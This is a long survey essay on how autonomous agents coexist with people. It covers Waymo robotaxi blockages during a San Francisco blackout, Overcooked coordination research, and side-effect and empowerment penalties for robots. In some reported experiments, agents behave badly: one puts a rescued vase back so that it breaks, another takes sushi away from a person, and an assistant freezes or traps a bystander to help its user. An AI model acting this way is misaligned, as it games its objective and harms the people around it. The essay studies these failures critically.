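On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymo taxis blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. ABC30's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* describes video in which two of the cars appeared to have hit each other, and the third, coming from the opposite direction, appeared to have stopped when it sensed them. According to InsideEVs, what looked like a Waymo technician then moved one car far enough for another to start driving. The footage doesn't establish the cause, but it shows that cars from the same company can still block each other.

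Two weeks later, a fire at a substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Fortune (2025) reported that some Waymo cars stopped in the middle of junctions, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. In this case the operator explained what went wrong.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars may also ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. On the day of one blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, so the traffic rule usually worked. But the blackout also caused a surge of requests for confirmation, and the workers fell behind.

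Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, that its cars wait until a worker has answered their request, which "usually happens promptly". At about 5 p.m. the number of requests rose far above normal, and some cars stayed at junctions while they waited. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, a total of at least 53 hours. Some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and in more than 96 percent of all 1,593 the car drove on by itself.

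Help was assumed to arrive quickly, but it didn't. The assumption is reasonable when cars run into trouble independently, but a blackout gives hundreds of them the same problem at once. Suppose the workers can answer ten requests a minute. They keep up if eight arrive each minute, but if twelve arrive, the queue grows by two a minute, and after half an hour a new request has to wait six minutes. The cars share the workers' limited time much as packets share a network link's limited capacity, but stopped cars also block the road while they wait.

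Predicting other drivers better wouldn't have shortened this queue. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety wouldn't have prevented the blockage either, because its proofs concern collisions, and a car waiting at a junction may not be in danger of one. Some robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, and clearing them may require moving particular cars first. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that this is difficult if the operator treats each car as independent instead of as part of a larger system.

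San Francisco identified 42 reported incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance's arrival by 40 minutes, and stopped cars blocked public transport vehicles in seven incidents. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, for a total of two and a half hours, most of it on hold. The city acknowledged that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout, and that its records probably miss many incidents.

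Waymo addressed the problem by giving its cars more information about their surroundings. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so cars there need to ask for confirmation less often. It also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic signals. The city asked regulators to go further and require emergency plans from operators, with stricter requirements for larger fleets.

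In July 2026, Moon reported that the US road safety regulator had identified a pattern of autonomous cars interfering with first responders and demanded that manufacturers fix it (*NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, 2026). The same month, San Francisco's mayor called for statewide standards for major events and emergencies after gridlock involving Waymo cars on the Fourth of July (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026).

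In November, Waymo recalled its robotaxis for a software update because of problems with closed freeway lanes and junctions where people direct traffic. According to Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, California had banned them from its freeways earlier that month after several incidents, including a car's attempt to drive past a moving police roadblock. In such places a police officer's instructions override the posted rules, so a car has to recognise that the usual convention no longer applies.

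## Two cooks in a shared kitchen

Cars that train only with copies of themselves can learn habits that human drivers don't share. Researchers have studied the same problem with people in Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players share a small kitchen and easily block each other. Collisions in the game are harmless, so researchers can easily pair many kinds of artificial cook with people and compare the results. The game has become a standard test of whether an agent needs a model of its partner.

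Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simplified version of the original video game for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). Players put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns both players 20 points. At each step, a player can move one square, stand still, or use whatever is in front of it. If both try to enter the same square at once, neither moves (*On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination*, 2024). Two cooks who meet in a passage can therefore block each other until one gives way.

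Most experiments use the same five kitchens.

| Kitchen | Layout | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | One small room | Not bumping into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Two rooms with one cook in each | Doing the jobs that each room makes easy |
| Coordination Ring | A narrow path around a central counter | Walking in the same direction |
| Forced Coordination | Two rooms, neither with everything needed | Passing items to the cook who can use them |
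| Counter Circuit | A longer path around a long counter | Passing onions across instead of carrying them around |

### Training with an imitation of people

Self-play has produced very strong players of competitive games such as Go. Carroll and colleagues argued that it works less well when players share a goal, because a partner's unexpected mistake hurts both players, while an opponent's mistake helps the agent. In their example, an agent makes a choice that will earn 8 points if its partner responds in the best way, but the partner makes a mistake and they earn only 1.

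To prepare an agent for human partners, they recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen, trained a network to imitate the players, and then trained the agent alongside that network. For comparison, they trained other agents by self-play or in a small population of agents that learned together.

Sixty people each played in all five kitchens with one kind of agent. The agent trained with the imitation player scored higher than the other two agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the rest. The imitation player was a poor model of people in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, so training with it may have helped less there.

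In Coordination Ring, the self-play agents usually expected everyone to walk in one direction at each stage of the task. When a person went the other way, the agents kept colliding with them until the person yielded. The agent trained with the imitation player was more flexible. It kept to the shorter route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of direction when carrying onions.

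People also learned to predict the self-play agents and keep out of their way. Carroll and colleagues suspected this was why the agents' disadvantage was smaller with people than with a simulated partner that couldn't learn. The robot that ignored people as they built towers benefited in the same way.

The designers used a model of people to train the successful agent, but the agent did not consult one during play. In simulation, they also tested a planner that consulted such a model before each move. The planner did well when the model matched its partner exactly, but it got stuck in loops when the partner was an imitation player trained on different recordings. An imperfect model can therefore be useful for training an agent but harmful to an agent that uses it to plan each move.

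### Varied partners instead of human data

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replied that an agent can prepare for people by training with a varied enough set of artificial partners. In their method, Fictitious Co-Play, they first trained 32 agents separately by self-play, so some might learn to walk clockwise and others anticlockwise. They saved each agent before training, halfway to its final score, and after training. They then trained a new agent with all 96 saved versions, which no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

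Differences in skill among the training partners mattered a great deal. An agent trained with partners of varied skill and a simulated human together served an average of 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with the fully trained versions. With an untrained partner that moved almost at random, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. The number of training partners mattered less. Increasing it from 4 to 32 raised the average with the simulated human from 8.4 to 10.6, but increasing it further to 128 raised the average only to 10.8.

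Strouse and colleagues then had 114 people each play 20 one-minute games with different agents. Pairs that included a Fictitious Co-Play agent served the most soups, and participants preferred these agents to all the others, including one trained with an imitation of people. The agent trained with the imitation was somewhat disadvantaged, because the researchers had recorded only five human games per kitchen, compared with about 16 in the earlier study.

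Fictitious Co-Play agents also moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. This suggests they collided less, since a blocked player stays where it is, but movement is an indirect measure of collisions. One participant said that some partners knew to move around people, while others "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

The agents learned to handle only the kinds of variation they met among their training partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a person who dislikes onions and wants to make tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent ignored the person's choice and added onions, which made the soup worthless. Its training partners had differed in skill and habits, but all had learned to maximise the same score. Strouse and colleagues had warned that their method could produce poor partners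 if the score didn't match what people wanted.

### One partner in many kitchens

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the kitchen instead of the partner. Their program can generate about 10¹⁷ different kitchens in which the cooks can make soup. They trained an agent by self-play in these kitchens, leaving out the five standard ones. The idea was that a habit such as always walking clockwise isn't much use when the walls, pots and onions are in different places from one kitchen to the next, so the agent has to learn more general ways of working with a partner.

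The researchers first tested this in a simpler game, in which two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must each go to a different goal square. Agents that trained by self-play on one arrangement often chose incompatible goals when they met separately trained agents. Agents that had trained on many arrangements scored 0.93 with separately trained partners on an arrangement they had never seen, close to the best possible score of 0.955. When the researchers added a second pair of goals that also earned a reward, the score fell to 0.40, still above the 0.25 for agents trained with varied partners. Training on many arrangements therefore did not fully solve the problem of choosing between several good plans.

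In Overcooked, the agents scored well with separately trained partners in the five standard kitchens. Agents trained in only one kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play agents, scored zero in 100 new kitchens.

Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents, half in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. Agents trained across kitchens scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play agents, even though only the Fictitious Co-Play agents had trained in those two kitchens. The agents trained across kitchens scored lower than agents trained with E3T, which adds random moves to the partner's behaviour during training and includes a separate network that predicts the partner's actions. The E3T agents had also trained in the test kitchens, so the experiment doesn't show how much the predictor contributed.

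The agents trained across kitchens had the fewest collisions with people. Participants rated them the least frustrating, the most consistent and the best at adapting. Jha and colleagues observed that these agents were much better at getting out of a player's way, and suggested that they had learned a general norm of avoiding collisions. However, an agent that adapts to a person with a poor strategy may serve fewer soups. The E3T agents served more soups but interfered more, so the score alone would not have shown which agents coexisted better with people.

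Training in many kitchens does not always prevent agents from developing private conventions. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, tested this in a game where two agents must meet at one of two goals. Agents trained by self-play across many arrangements did well with familiar partners but scored much lower with new ones. Even in Overcooked, separately trained agents behaved differently in the same situation. For example, some cooks holding an onion near a pot preferred to use that pot, while others preferred to walk on.

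Zhang and colleagues therefore varied both partners and kitchens. Jha and colleagues had tried a similar combination, but it earned only 28 points in the standard kitchens, while training across kitchens alone earned 131. Zhang and colleagues also trained their network to predict the next state of the kitchen. That state depends partly on the partner's next move, so the network has to learn something about the partner to predict it. Without this prediction task, the agents did worse with separately trained partners.

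In a study with 73 people, again in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the new agents scored higher than five other kinds, including Fictitious Co-Play and agents trained across kitchens by self-play. Participants also rated them as less frustrating and as interfering less. The study didn't compare them with E3T. The method needs no recordings of people, but it trains the network to make predictions that depend on its partner, so its success isn't evidence that agents can do without a partner model.

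### New partners or new situations

An agent may fail with a new partner because the partner follows a different convention or leads it into situations it has never seen. For example, Carroll and colleagues' agents made little progress when a person left plates on several counters, although the agents could do every remaining step. Carroll and colleagues had considered unfamiliar situations as an explanation for their results but thought this was unlikely to be the main one.

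In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested it by training ten agents separately in each kitchen. They paired the agents with each other, saved every tenth position from these games, and started new training games from the saved positions. The agents still trained only with copies of themselves. The table compares their average scores with those of agents given ordinary self-play training.

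| Kitchen | Ordinary training, with a copy | Ordinary training, with another agent | Varied starts, with a copy | Varied starts, with another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

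In Cramped Room and Asymmetric Advantages, ordinary self-play agents did about as well with other agents as with copies of themselves. In the remaining kitchens, varied starting positions greatly improved scores with other agents. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures in Overcooked come from unfamiliar situations, and that the game is therefore a poor test of coordination with new partners.

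The evidence is strongest for Forced Coordination, where the gap between agents' scores with a copy of themselves and with another agent almost disappeared. In Coordination Ring, agents still scored 71 points less with another agent, or three to four soups' worth. The saved positions also came from games between the agents that later met in the test, so although these agents never trained together, they had practised in situations that their future partners helped to create. People might lead them into situations they had not practised.

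Gessler and colleagues also designed new kitchens in which cooks can't see everything and may have to learn the recipe from each other. Practice in more situations wasn't enough in these kitchens. A cook that can't see the recipe has to work out what its partner's behaviour means, and two separately trained cooks may use different signals.

### How much a cook must know in advance

Lauffer and colleagues applied their idea of strategic equivalence to several short versions of the game. They counted the classes of partner policies that a cook must tell apart to play optimally. If there is only one class, the cook doesn't need to know in advance which policy its partner follows.

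| Kitchen | What the cooks have to do | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | Put an onion and a tomato in the same pot | 1 |
| Schelling | Take turns on a central square to put two onions in pots | 2 |
| Locked-In | Put a tomato in the pot, then an onion exactly one step later | 2 |
| Locked-In with the view blocked | The same, without seeing each other | 6 |

In the Schelling kitchen, the classes differ in which cook uses the central square first. In Locked-In, they differ in which cook fetches the tomato. If the cooks can't see each other, they must also agree in advance whether the tomato goes in at step 4, 5 or 6. Two choices of cook and three choices of step give six classes.

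The result for Coordination Ring is surprising, because self-play agents collide with people and with each other there. Lauffer and colleagues explain that a cook can watch which way its partner goes and respond. The cook needs no agreement in advance, but it must be able to observe its partner and know what to do in any situation that arises. Gessler and colleagues' experiment suggests that self-play agents often don't know what to do in some of those situations.

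The calculation also considers only partners who play optimally from any situation they reach, which excludes a person who insists on walking anticlockwise whatever the other cook does. The games last only 11 steps in Coordination Ring and 7 or 8 in the other kitchens, compared with hundreds in the experiments with people. The result therefore shows that the kitchen doesn't require cooks to agree on a convention beforehand, but it doesn't show that an agent can ignore the person it is working with.

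According to Lauffer and colleagues, advance knowledge of the other cook matters in Overcooked only when both cooks must choose between incompatible plans at the same moment. Such moments are rare when the cooks can see each other, which would explain why Strouse and colleagues could do well without human data.

When a partner is out of sight, an agent can also estimate the partner's position. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) describes a component that starts from where the agent last saw its partner and considers places the partner could have reached since. If the partner disappeared three steps ago, it is probably within three squares of that position. The agent's ordinary memory could in principle hold the same information, but the researchers trained a separate component to make sure it was kept.

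### Looking for a partner model inside a network

Agents without such a component may still learn to model their partners. To find out, researchers can record a network's hidden state, the numbers it carries from one step to the next, in many games. They then train a simple program, called a probe, to predict a fact about the partner from the hidden state. If the probe succeeds in games it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information about that fact.

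In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used probes on agents in Overcooked. They trained an agent with partners that differed in how quickly they prepared ingredients and served soup. The agent could tell its partner which job to do but couldn't see the partner's speeds directly. It received rewards for preparing and serving soup but not for predicting its partner, and it had no component designed to model one.

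The researchers then tested the agent with 46 partners in five kitchens. At the start of a game, probes predicted a partner's speeds no better than probes trained on random numbers, but they improved as the agent gained experience with the partner. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through the game with one that had the opposite strengths. Soup production recovered after the change, and the new partner spent most of its time on the job it did faster.

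Probes were much less accurate for agents that couldn't assign jobs, even when they had trained with the same variety of partners. An agent that can assign jobs can use the knowledge that a partner is slow at serving by giving that partner another job. For an agent that can't, the information has less effect on its best response, so it also matters less by Lauffer and colleagues' standard.

Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained agents that could sense only their own square and what they were carrying. These agents served an average of 9.4 soups per game with partners that ranged from reliable to erratic. Similar agents trained with only one partner served 5.8, and agents without memory served 1.1. Agents that can't see also need memory to find their way around, so the comparison with single-partner agents is better evidence that the agents learned to adapt to others.

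These probes tested for information about a partner's ability, not its intentions. A blog post, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a test for intentions in a simpler game. Two agents start in a shared area, and each goes to a private goal at the end of one of three corridors. They lose points if they collide. A probe predicted one agent's corridor from the other's hidden state. Its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 at the start, no better than chance, to 0.90 by the fifth step.

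The probe may have detected something simpler than an inferred intention. After a few steps, an agent's position often reveals which corridor it is heading for, so the probe could succeed even if the hidden state only recorded that position. The two agents also used the same network weights, and the author acknowledged that the probe might have succeeded because of this rather than because one agent had worked out the other's goal from its movements.

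A successful probe also doesn't show that the agent uses the information. To test whether it did, the author changed the hidden state to represent a different corridor for the partner. The probabilities of the agent's next actions changed slightly, but its longer-term behaviour did not. For two of the three corridors, the effect was no larger than that of a random change. The agent might not have been using the information, or might have been using it in a form the probe had not identified. Because a probe can miss information in this way, a failed probe doesn't prove that a network has no model of its partner.

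A similar intervention on an Overcooked agent altered the part of its hidden state that a probe associated with dishes. The pair's score fell by 20 points, the value of one soup. But the network had compressed the whole kitchen into 64 numbers, so it was unclear whether the change had affected the agent's representation of its partner, of a dish's location, or of something else.

Zhang and colleagues' experiment provides better evidence that predictive information is useful, because removing the prediction task reduced performance. Their network predicted a partner's movements much better than chance, and its hidden state contained information about the partner's skill. But predicting the next state also teaches an agent how the kitchen works, so some of the improvement may have come from that rather than from modelling the partner.

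Researchers also continue to build separate partner models. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) describes a network that takes a fixed list of intentions, such as picking up an onion, and estimates the probability of each. The list makes the predictions easier to interpret, but someone has to choose the intentions in advance.

A separate model can also slow training. Höpner (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Relational Forward Models*, studied agents that learned to cooperate in simple grid games. In one game, agents with a network that predicted others' actions needed less practice to reach a given score. But the predictions took so much computation that agents without the network reached the same score up to ten hours sooner.

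### What the kitchens leave out

The standard Overcooked kitchens have only a few routes and pots, and there is little to do except make soup. Training across many generated kitchens adds some variety, but these are still variations on the five standard layouts, with the same basic tasks. Carrying an unfamiliar object through a real kitchen with a person would involve many situations that these agents never face.

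The range of partners is narrow too. Simulated partners mostly differ in skill, speed, randomness or the habits they happened to learn. The human participants were paid recruits from online platforms who played briefly with each agent, so the studies provide little evidence of how people and agents adapt to each other over weeks. Most experiments also involve only two cooks. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) includes tests with three, in kitchens where cooks have to work together to do well.

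Studies have not always measured collisions separately. Carroll and colleagues measured success mainly by the score, which can be high even if the person does most of the avoiding. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports a study with 40 people that counted both soups delivered and collisions per delivery. The second measure distinguishes pairs that collide often because they work quickly from pairs that collide often and deliver little.

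The main limitation for studying coexistence is that both cooks receive the same reward. If an agent blocks its partner and delays a soup, it loses as much as the partner does. So, unlike the robot that sorts its parcels in a doorway, it has a reason to learn to move aside even if it has no idea what its partner wants. Sharing a reward also removes most conflicts of interest, except where people want something the score doesn't measure, as with the tomato soup. If each cook has a separate recipe, an agent can do its own job perfectly while making the other's impossible.

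## Robots that weigh their effect on other people's tasks

A household robot is making a sandwich for one person when someone else starts to cook. Both need the dish rack, but neither needs the other's meal to succeed. *Entropy based blending of policies for multi-agent coexistence* (Rother, Herbert and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce coexistence environments, where agents have separate goals but could all succeed. The cooks in Overcooked share a reward, but the sandwich robot loses no reward if it stands at the rack while the cook waits. It therefore can't learn from its own reward that it is in the way.

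Rother and colleagues expect people to reject a robot that ignores bystanders, but also one that neglects its own task whenever somebody is nearby. Researchers have tried to avoid both problems by adding a term for side effects or for other agents to the robot's objective. The proposals differ in how much the robot must know about the cook, from nothing to an estimate of which recipe the cook is following.

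### Penalties that need no model of anyone

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, which penalises a robot for changing what it could achieve later. The designer gives the robot a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The robot's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* is then

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Σ|*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)| / Σ*Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅).

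*R* is the reward for the robot's actual task, ∅ means doing nothing, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. *Qᵢ* is the total reward the robot could expect if it pursued auxiliary goal *i* from then on. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, and the robot could earn 10 from each after doing nothing. If knocking over the dish rack would reduce one of these to 4, the penalty is *λ* × 6/20, or about 0.2 if *λ* is 0.67.

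Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. On one, a person paces across the robot's path, and contact removes the person from the grid. On another, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the robot can stop it. The penalised robot avoided the person and did not stop the pallet, although it had no information about what people or pallets were for. As few as five random auxiliary goals were enough. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) extended the method to much larger, randomly generated worlds, where one auxiliary goal was enough.

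The penalty protects the cook only to the extent that interfering with the cook changes the robot's own options. Removing a person from the grid changes what the robot can do later, but standing in front of the dish rack hardly does, because the robot can step aside at any time.

Doing nothing also carries no penalty, so a robot already at the rack is not penalized for staying there. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which reduces every *Qᵢ* to zero, so the reward for finishing is 1 − *λ*. If *λ* is above 1, this reward is negative, and the robot in these tests never finishes its task.

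*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) rewards a robot for remaining able to do other tasks afterwards. A possible task that would take *n* steps counts as *γⁿ*, where *γ* is slightly below 1, and the robot receives a multiple of the average over all possible tasks. The simplest version gives the robot a reason to interfere with people. In one test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a person who will eat it. The robot takes the dish off the belt because it could not do any task involving the sushi once the person had eaten it.

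To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the robot with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the robot needs *n* steps for a task and the imaginary robot needs *m*, the task counts as the smaller of *γⁿ* and *γᵐ*. The robot gains nothing by saving the sushi, because the imaginary robot has lost it. When the values were calculated exactly, the comparison reduced interference from every episode to none. When a neural network estimated them, it reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05.

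"Doing nothing" can mean doing nothing from now on or never having acted, and comparing a robot's effects with either can go wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind will knock over a vase unless the robot closes the door. If the comparison starts once the door is open, the vase would break even if the robot did nothing, so the robot has no reason to go back and close the door. Turner and colleagues found the opposite problem when they compared a robot with one that had never acted. The robot earned its reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then put the vase back so that it would break.

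### Keeping another agent's choices open

A robot can protect the cook more directly by estimating the cook's options instead of its own. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to maximise the choices available to another agent, the leader, without telling the helpers the leader's goal. They reasoned that being able to reach many situations is useful for most goals.

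The researchers measured choice in three ways. Discrete choice is the number of situations the leader can reach within *n* steps. Entropic choice also depends on how likely each situation is. If the leader is equally likely to end up on any of four squares, its entropic choice is 2 bits. This falls to 1 bit if the helper blocks two of the squares, and to 0 if only one is left. Immediate choice applies the same calculation to only the leader's next action, which is much quicker to compute.

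In one test, the leader could reach an apple only if the helper stood on a switch that held a door open. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end corridor, and the helper only had to keep out of the way. Helpers that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future succeeded in both. But some short-sighted helpers blocked the entrance to the corridor, because they were trying to protect the leader's options and it would have had few choices in a dead end.

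A related approach is to increase a person's empowerment, a measure of how much their actions influence what happens next. *AvE* (2020) describes an assistant that clears a path without carrying the person to the goal. Franzmeyer and colleagues ran this method on their two tests, but none of the look-ahead lengths they tried worked in both. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) introduces a way to estimate a similar quantity in more complicated settings, including Overcooked.

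Franzmeyer and colleagues also tried a foraging game in which two agents must stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. The leader collected about as much with a helper rewarded only for how much immediate choice the leader had as with one that shared the leader's reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice shielded it from pursuers better than helpers that shared its reward. The researchers suggest this was because choice gives feedback at every step, whereas the leader's own reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches it.

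In both games, the training program calculated choice directly from the leader's policy. The helpers therefore didn't need to know the leader's goal, but their training relied on a perfect model of its next action. They also had no tasks of their own, so they never had to decide how much to sacrifice for the leader. Immediate choice is also a weak measure in a kitchen, because a cook who knows exactly which plate to fetch has almost no entropy in their next action, even when the path is completely clear.

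### Helping one person at another's expense

If the sandwich robot keeps options open only for the person who asked for the sandwich, the cook may lose options. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using random five-by-five grids where an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued separate goals. One kind of assistant maximised the user's empowerment, and another inferred the user's goal and worked towards it. The table shows how often the bystander ended up with less empowerment than if the assistant had acted at random.

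| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The percentages measure how common the loss was but not its size. They also show that a better model of one person can make things worse for another. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise. The other kind of assistant had less reason to freeze the bystander because it assumed, when calculating the user's empowerment, that the bystander would move at random. Even this crude model of the bystander seems to have helped.

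Some assistants caused harm without intervening directly. One that could push boxes but not pull them came to rest on the bystander's goal. Another left a bystander trapped behind a box in a corner, because the user would never need to go to that corner. A penalty that treats inaction as harmless would not discourage either behavior.

In a preliminary test, Yang and colleagues gave equal weight to the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They used 106 layouts in which an assistant working only for the user had reduced the bystander's empowerment. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of the layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user's reward fell significantly. If both people need the same space, the assistant can't fully restore the bystander's empowerment without some loss to the user.

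### Weighing what others may want

Counting the cook's options gives a route to the dish rack the same weight as a route to an empty corner. To tell them apart, a robot needs some idea of what the cook values. One shortcut is for the robot to estimate the reward it would get in the cook's position. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) takes this approach and acknowledges that it assumes the robot's own rewards are a useful guide to those of others. A robot that values being near its charger would wrongly expect the cook to value the same.

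Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead give the robot a list of reward functions that each other agent might have, with a probability for each. When everyone acts at the same time, the robot's augmented reward is

*r* = *α*₁*r*₁ + *α*₂E[*r*₂] + *α*₃E[*r*₃] + …

Here *r*₁ is the robot's own reward, and E[*r*₂] is agent 2's average reward over the possibilities on the list. The caring coefficients, *α*, set how much each agent counts. Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.8 to the cook making soup and 0.2 to the cook making salad. If moving a pot lowers a soup-maker's reward by 5 and doesn't affect a salad-maker's, the effect on the cook lowers the robot's total reward by 4*α*₂.

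Alamdari and colleagues demonstrated the method on a grid with a workshop. Two robots each have to collect wood, a hammer and a key, make a box in the workshop and leave. There is only one key, and each step carries a 1-point penalty. The second robot follows fixed rules, while the first learns with *α*₁ = 1 and various values of *α*₂.

| *α*₂ | What the first robot does | Its own reward | Second robot's reward | Total |
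|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Uses the key first, then returns it | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The thresholds follow from the rewards. If the first robot returns the key, it loses 1 point and spares the second robot a loss of 90, so returning the key is worthwhile once 90*α*₂ exceeds 1. If it also waits, it loses another 8 points and spares the second robot a loss of 8, so waiting is worthwhile only if *α*₂ exceeds 1. A very small amount of concern therefore prevents nearly all the interference here, and concern above 1 only moves the remaining 8-point loss from the second robot to the first.

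Strong concern for one agent can create interference for another. In a second example, three agents are heading for an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the robot goes around the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it also spends 50 points on a fence to keep the third agent out. The robot would count that agent's walk through the garden as a loss of 200, so it builds the fence even though this forces the agent to take a longer route.

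Designers can also replace the average with the worst case, or count only losses and ignore improvements. Alamdari and colleagues illustrate the difference with a doll that several agents will want to play with later. A robot that uses the average moves the doll closer to most of them. One that uses the worst case moves it closer to whoever is furthest away, and one that counts only losses leaves the doll alone because moving it would harm one agent.

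All these versions depend on the list of possible rewards, and Alamdari and colleagues did not address how to obtain a realistic one. If the list is wrong, the robot may make others worse off while calculating that it has made them better off. The rewards may also be on different scales, which makes the coefficients hard to set.

In another version, the others act only after the robot has finished, and the robot takes their future rewards into account when it finishes. If they are likely to do badly, the robot can avoid the penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that it will still finish if it receives a negative reward at every step and weighs later rewards as heavily as earlier ones.

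### Inferring the cook's recipe

Rother and colleagues' robot estimates what the cook is doing and considers how each of its own possible actions would affect the cook's task. They train the parts of the system separately and combine them only when the robot is at work. The robot has a task policy for each task it might do and an interaction policy for each task somebody else might be doing.

An interaction policy learns to maximise impact, the difference an action makes to the other agent's expected reward. Rother and colleagues define it by comparing two futures. In one, the robot takes the action and then does nothing. In the other, it does nothing from the start. They calculate it as

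impact = *r* + *V*(after) − *V*(before),

where *r* is the reward the other agent gets during the step and *V* is the reward it can expect from then on. If the cook can expect 5 points now and 9 once the robot has put a carrot within reach, putting it there has an impact of 4. Using up the carrot in the sandwich might have an impact of −4.

The robot gets these values by learning to do the cook's task itself. It then trains its interaction policy alongside a copy of itself that does that task. This lets it practise without the people it will later meet, but only for tasks it has learned.

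Another neural network infers which task each person is doing. It takes the current state of the kitchen and the two previous states, and gives a probability for each task on a fixed list. Rother and colleagues trained it on recorded episodes in which they knew the agents' goals. The robot therefore has an explicit model of others that includes their goals but not their beliefs.

At each step, the robot combines its own task policy with the interaction policies. The task policy gets a weight of 1 minus its normalised entropy, which measures how evenly it spreads probability across the available actions. With four actions, the weight is 1 if the policy puts all its probability on one action, 0.5 if it splits it equally between two, and 0 if it splits it equally among all four. The interaction policies share the remaining weight. Each interaction policy's share depends on how probable the corresponding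 task is and how much it differs from the task policy.

The robot then raises each policy's probabilities to the power of its weight, multiplies them and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the sandwich robot could equally well fetch the bread or the cheese next, and its other two actions are useless. Its task policy gives the four actions probabilities of 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, so that policy's weight is 0.5. The cook needs the space next to the bread, so the interaction policy gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1. The robot then fetches the bread with probability 0.27 and the cheese with probability 0.73, which helps the cook without hindering the robot's own task.

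Rother and colleagues justify the weighting with a mathematical argument that mixing in another policy tends to harm task performance less when the task policy gives its actions nearly equal probability. But these probabilities only roughly indicate how much performance would suffer, because a trained policy can put almost all its probability on one action even when another is nearly as good. The robot then gives the cook almost no weight, even if the cook stands to lose a lot.

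### Cooking and navigation tests

Rother and colleagues tested the method in CookingZoo, a simulated kitchen where each agent can have a separate recipe. The robot worked on the left and the others on the right. Each of the others needed one ingredient from the robot's side, so they couldn't finish without its help. In a navigation test, agents moved to target areas and also gained or lost reward depending on where the others stood.

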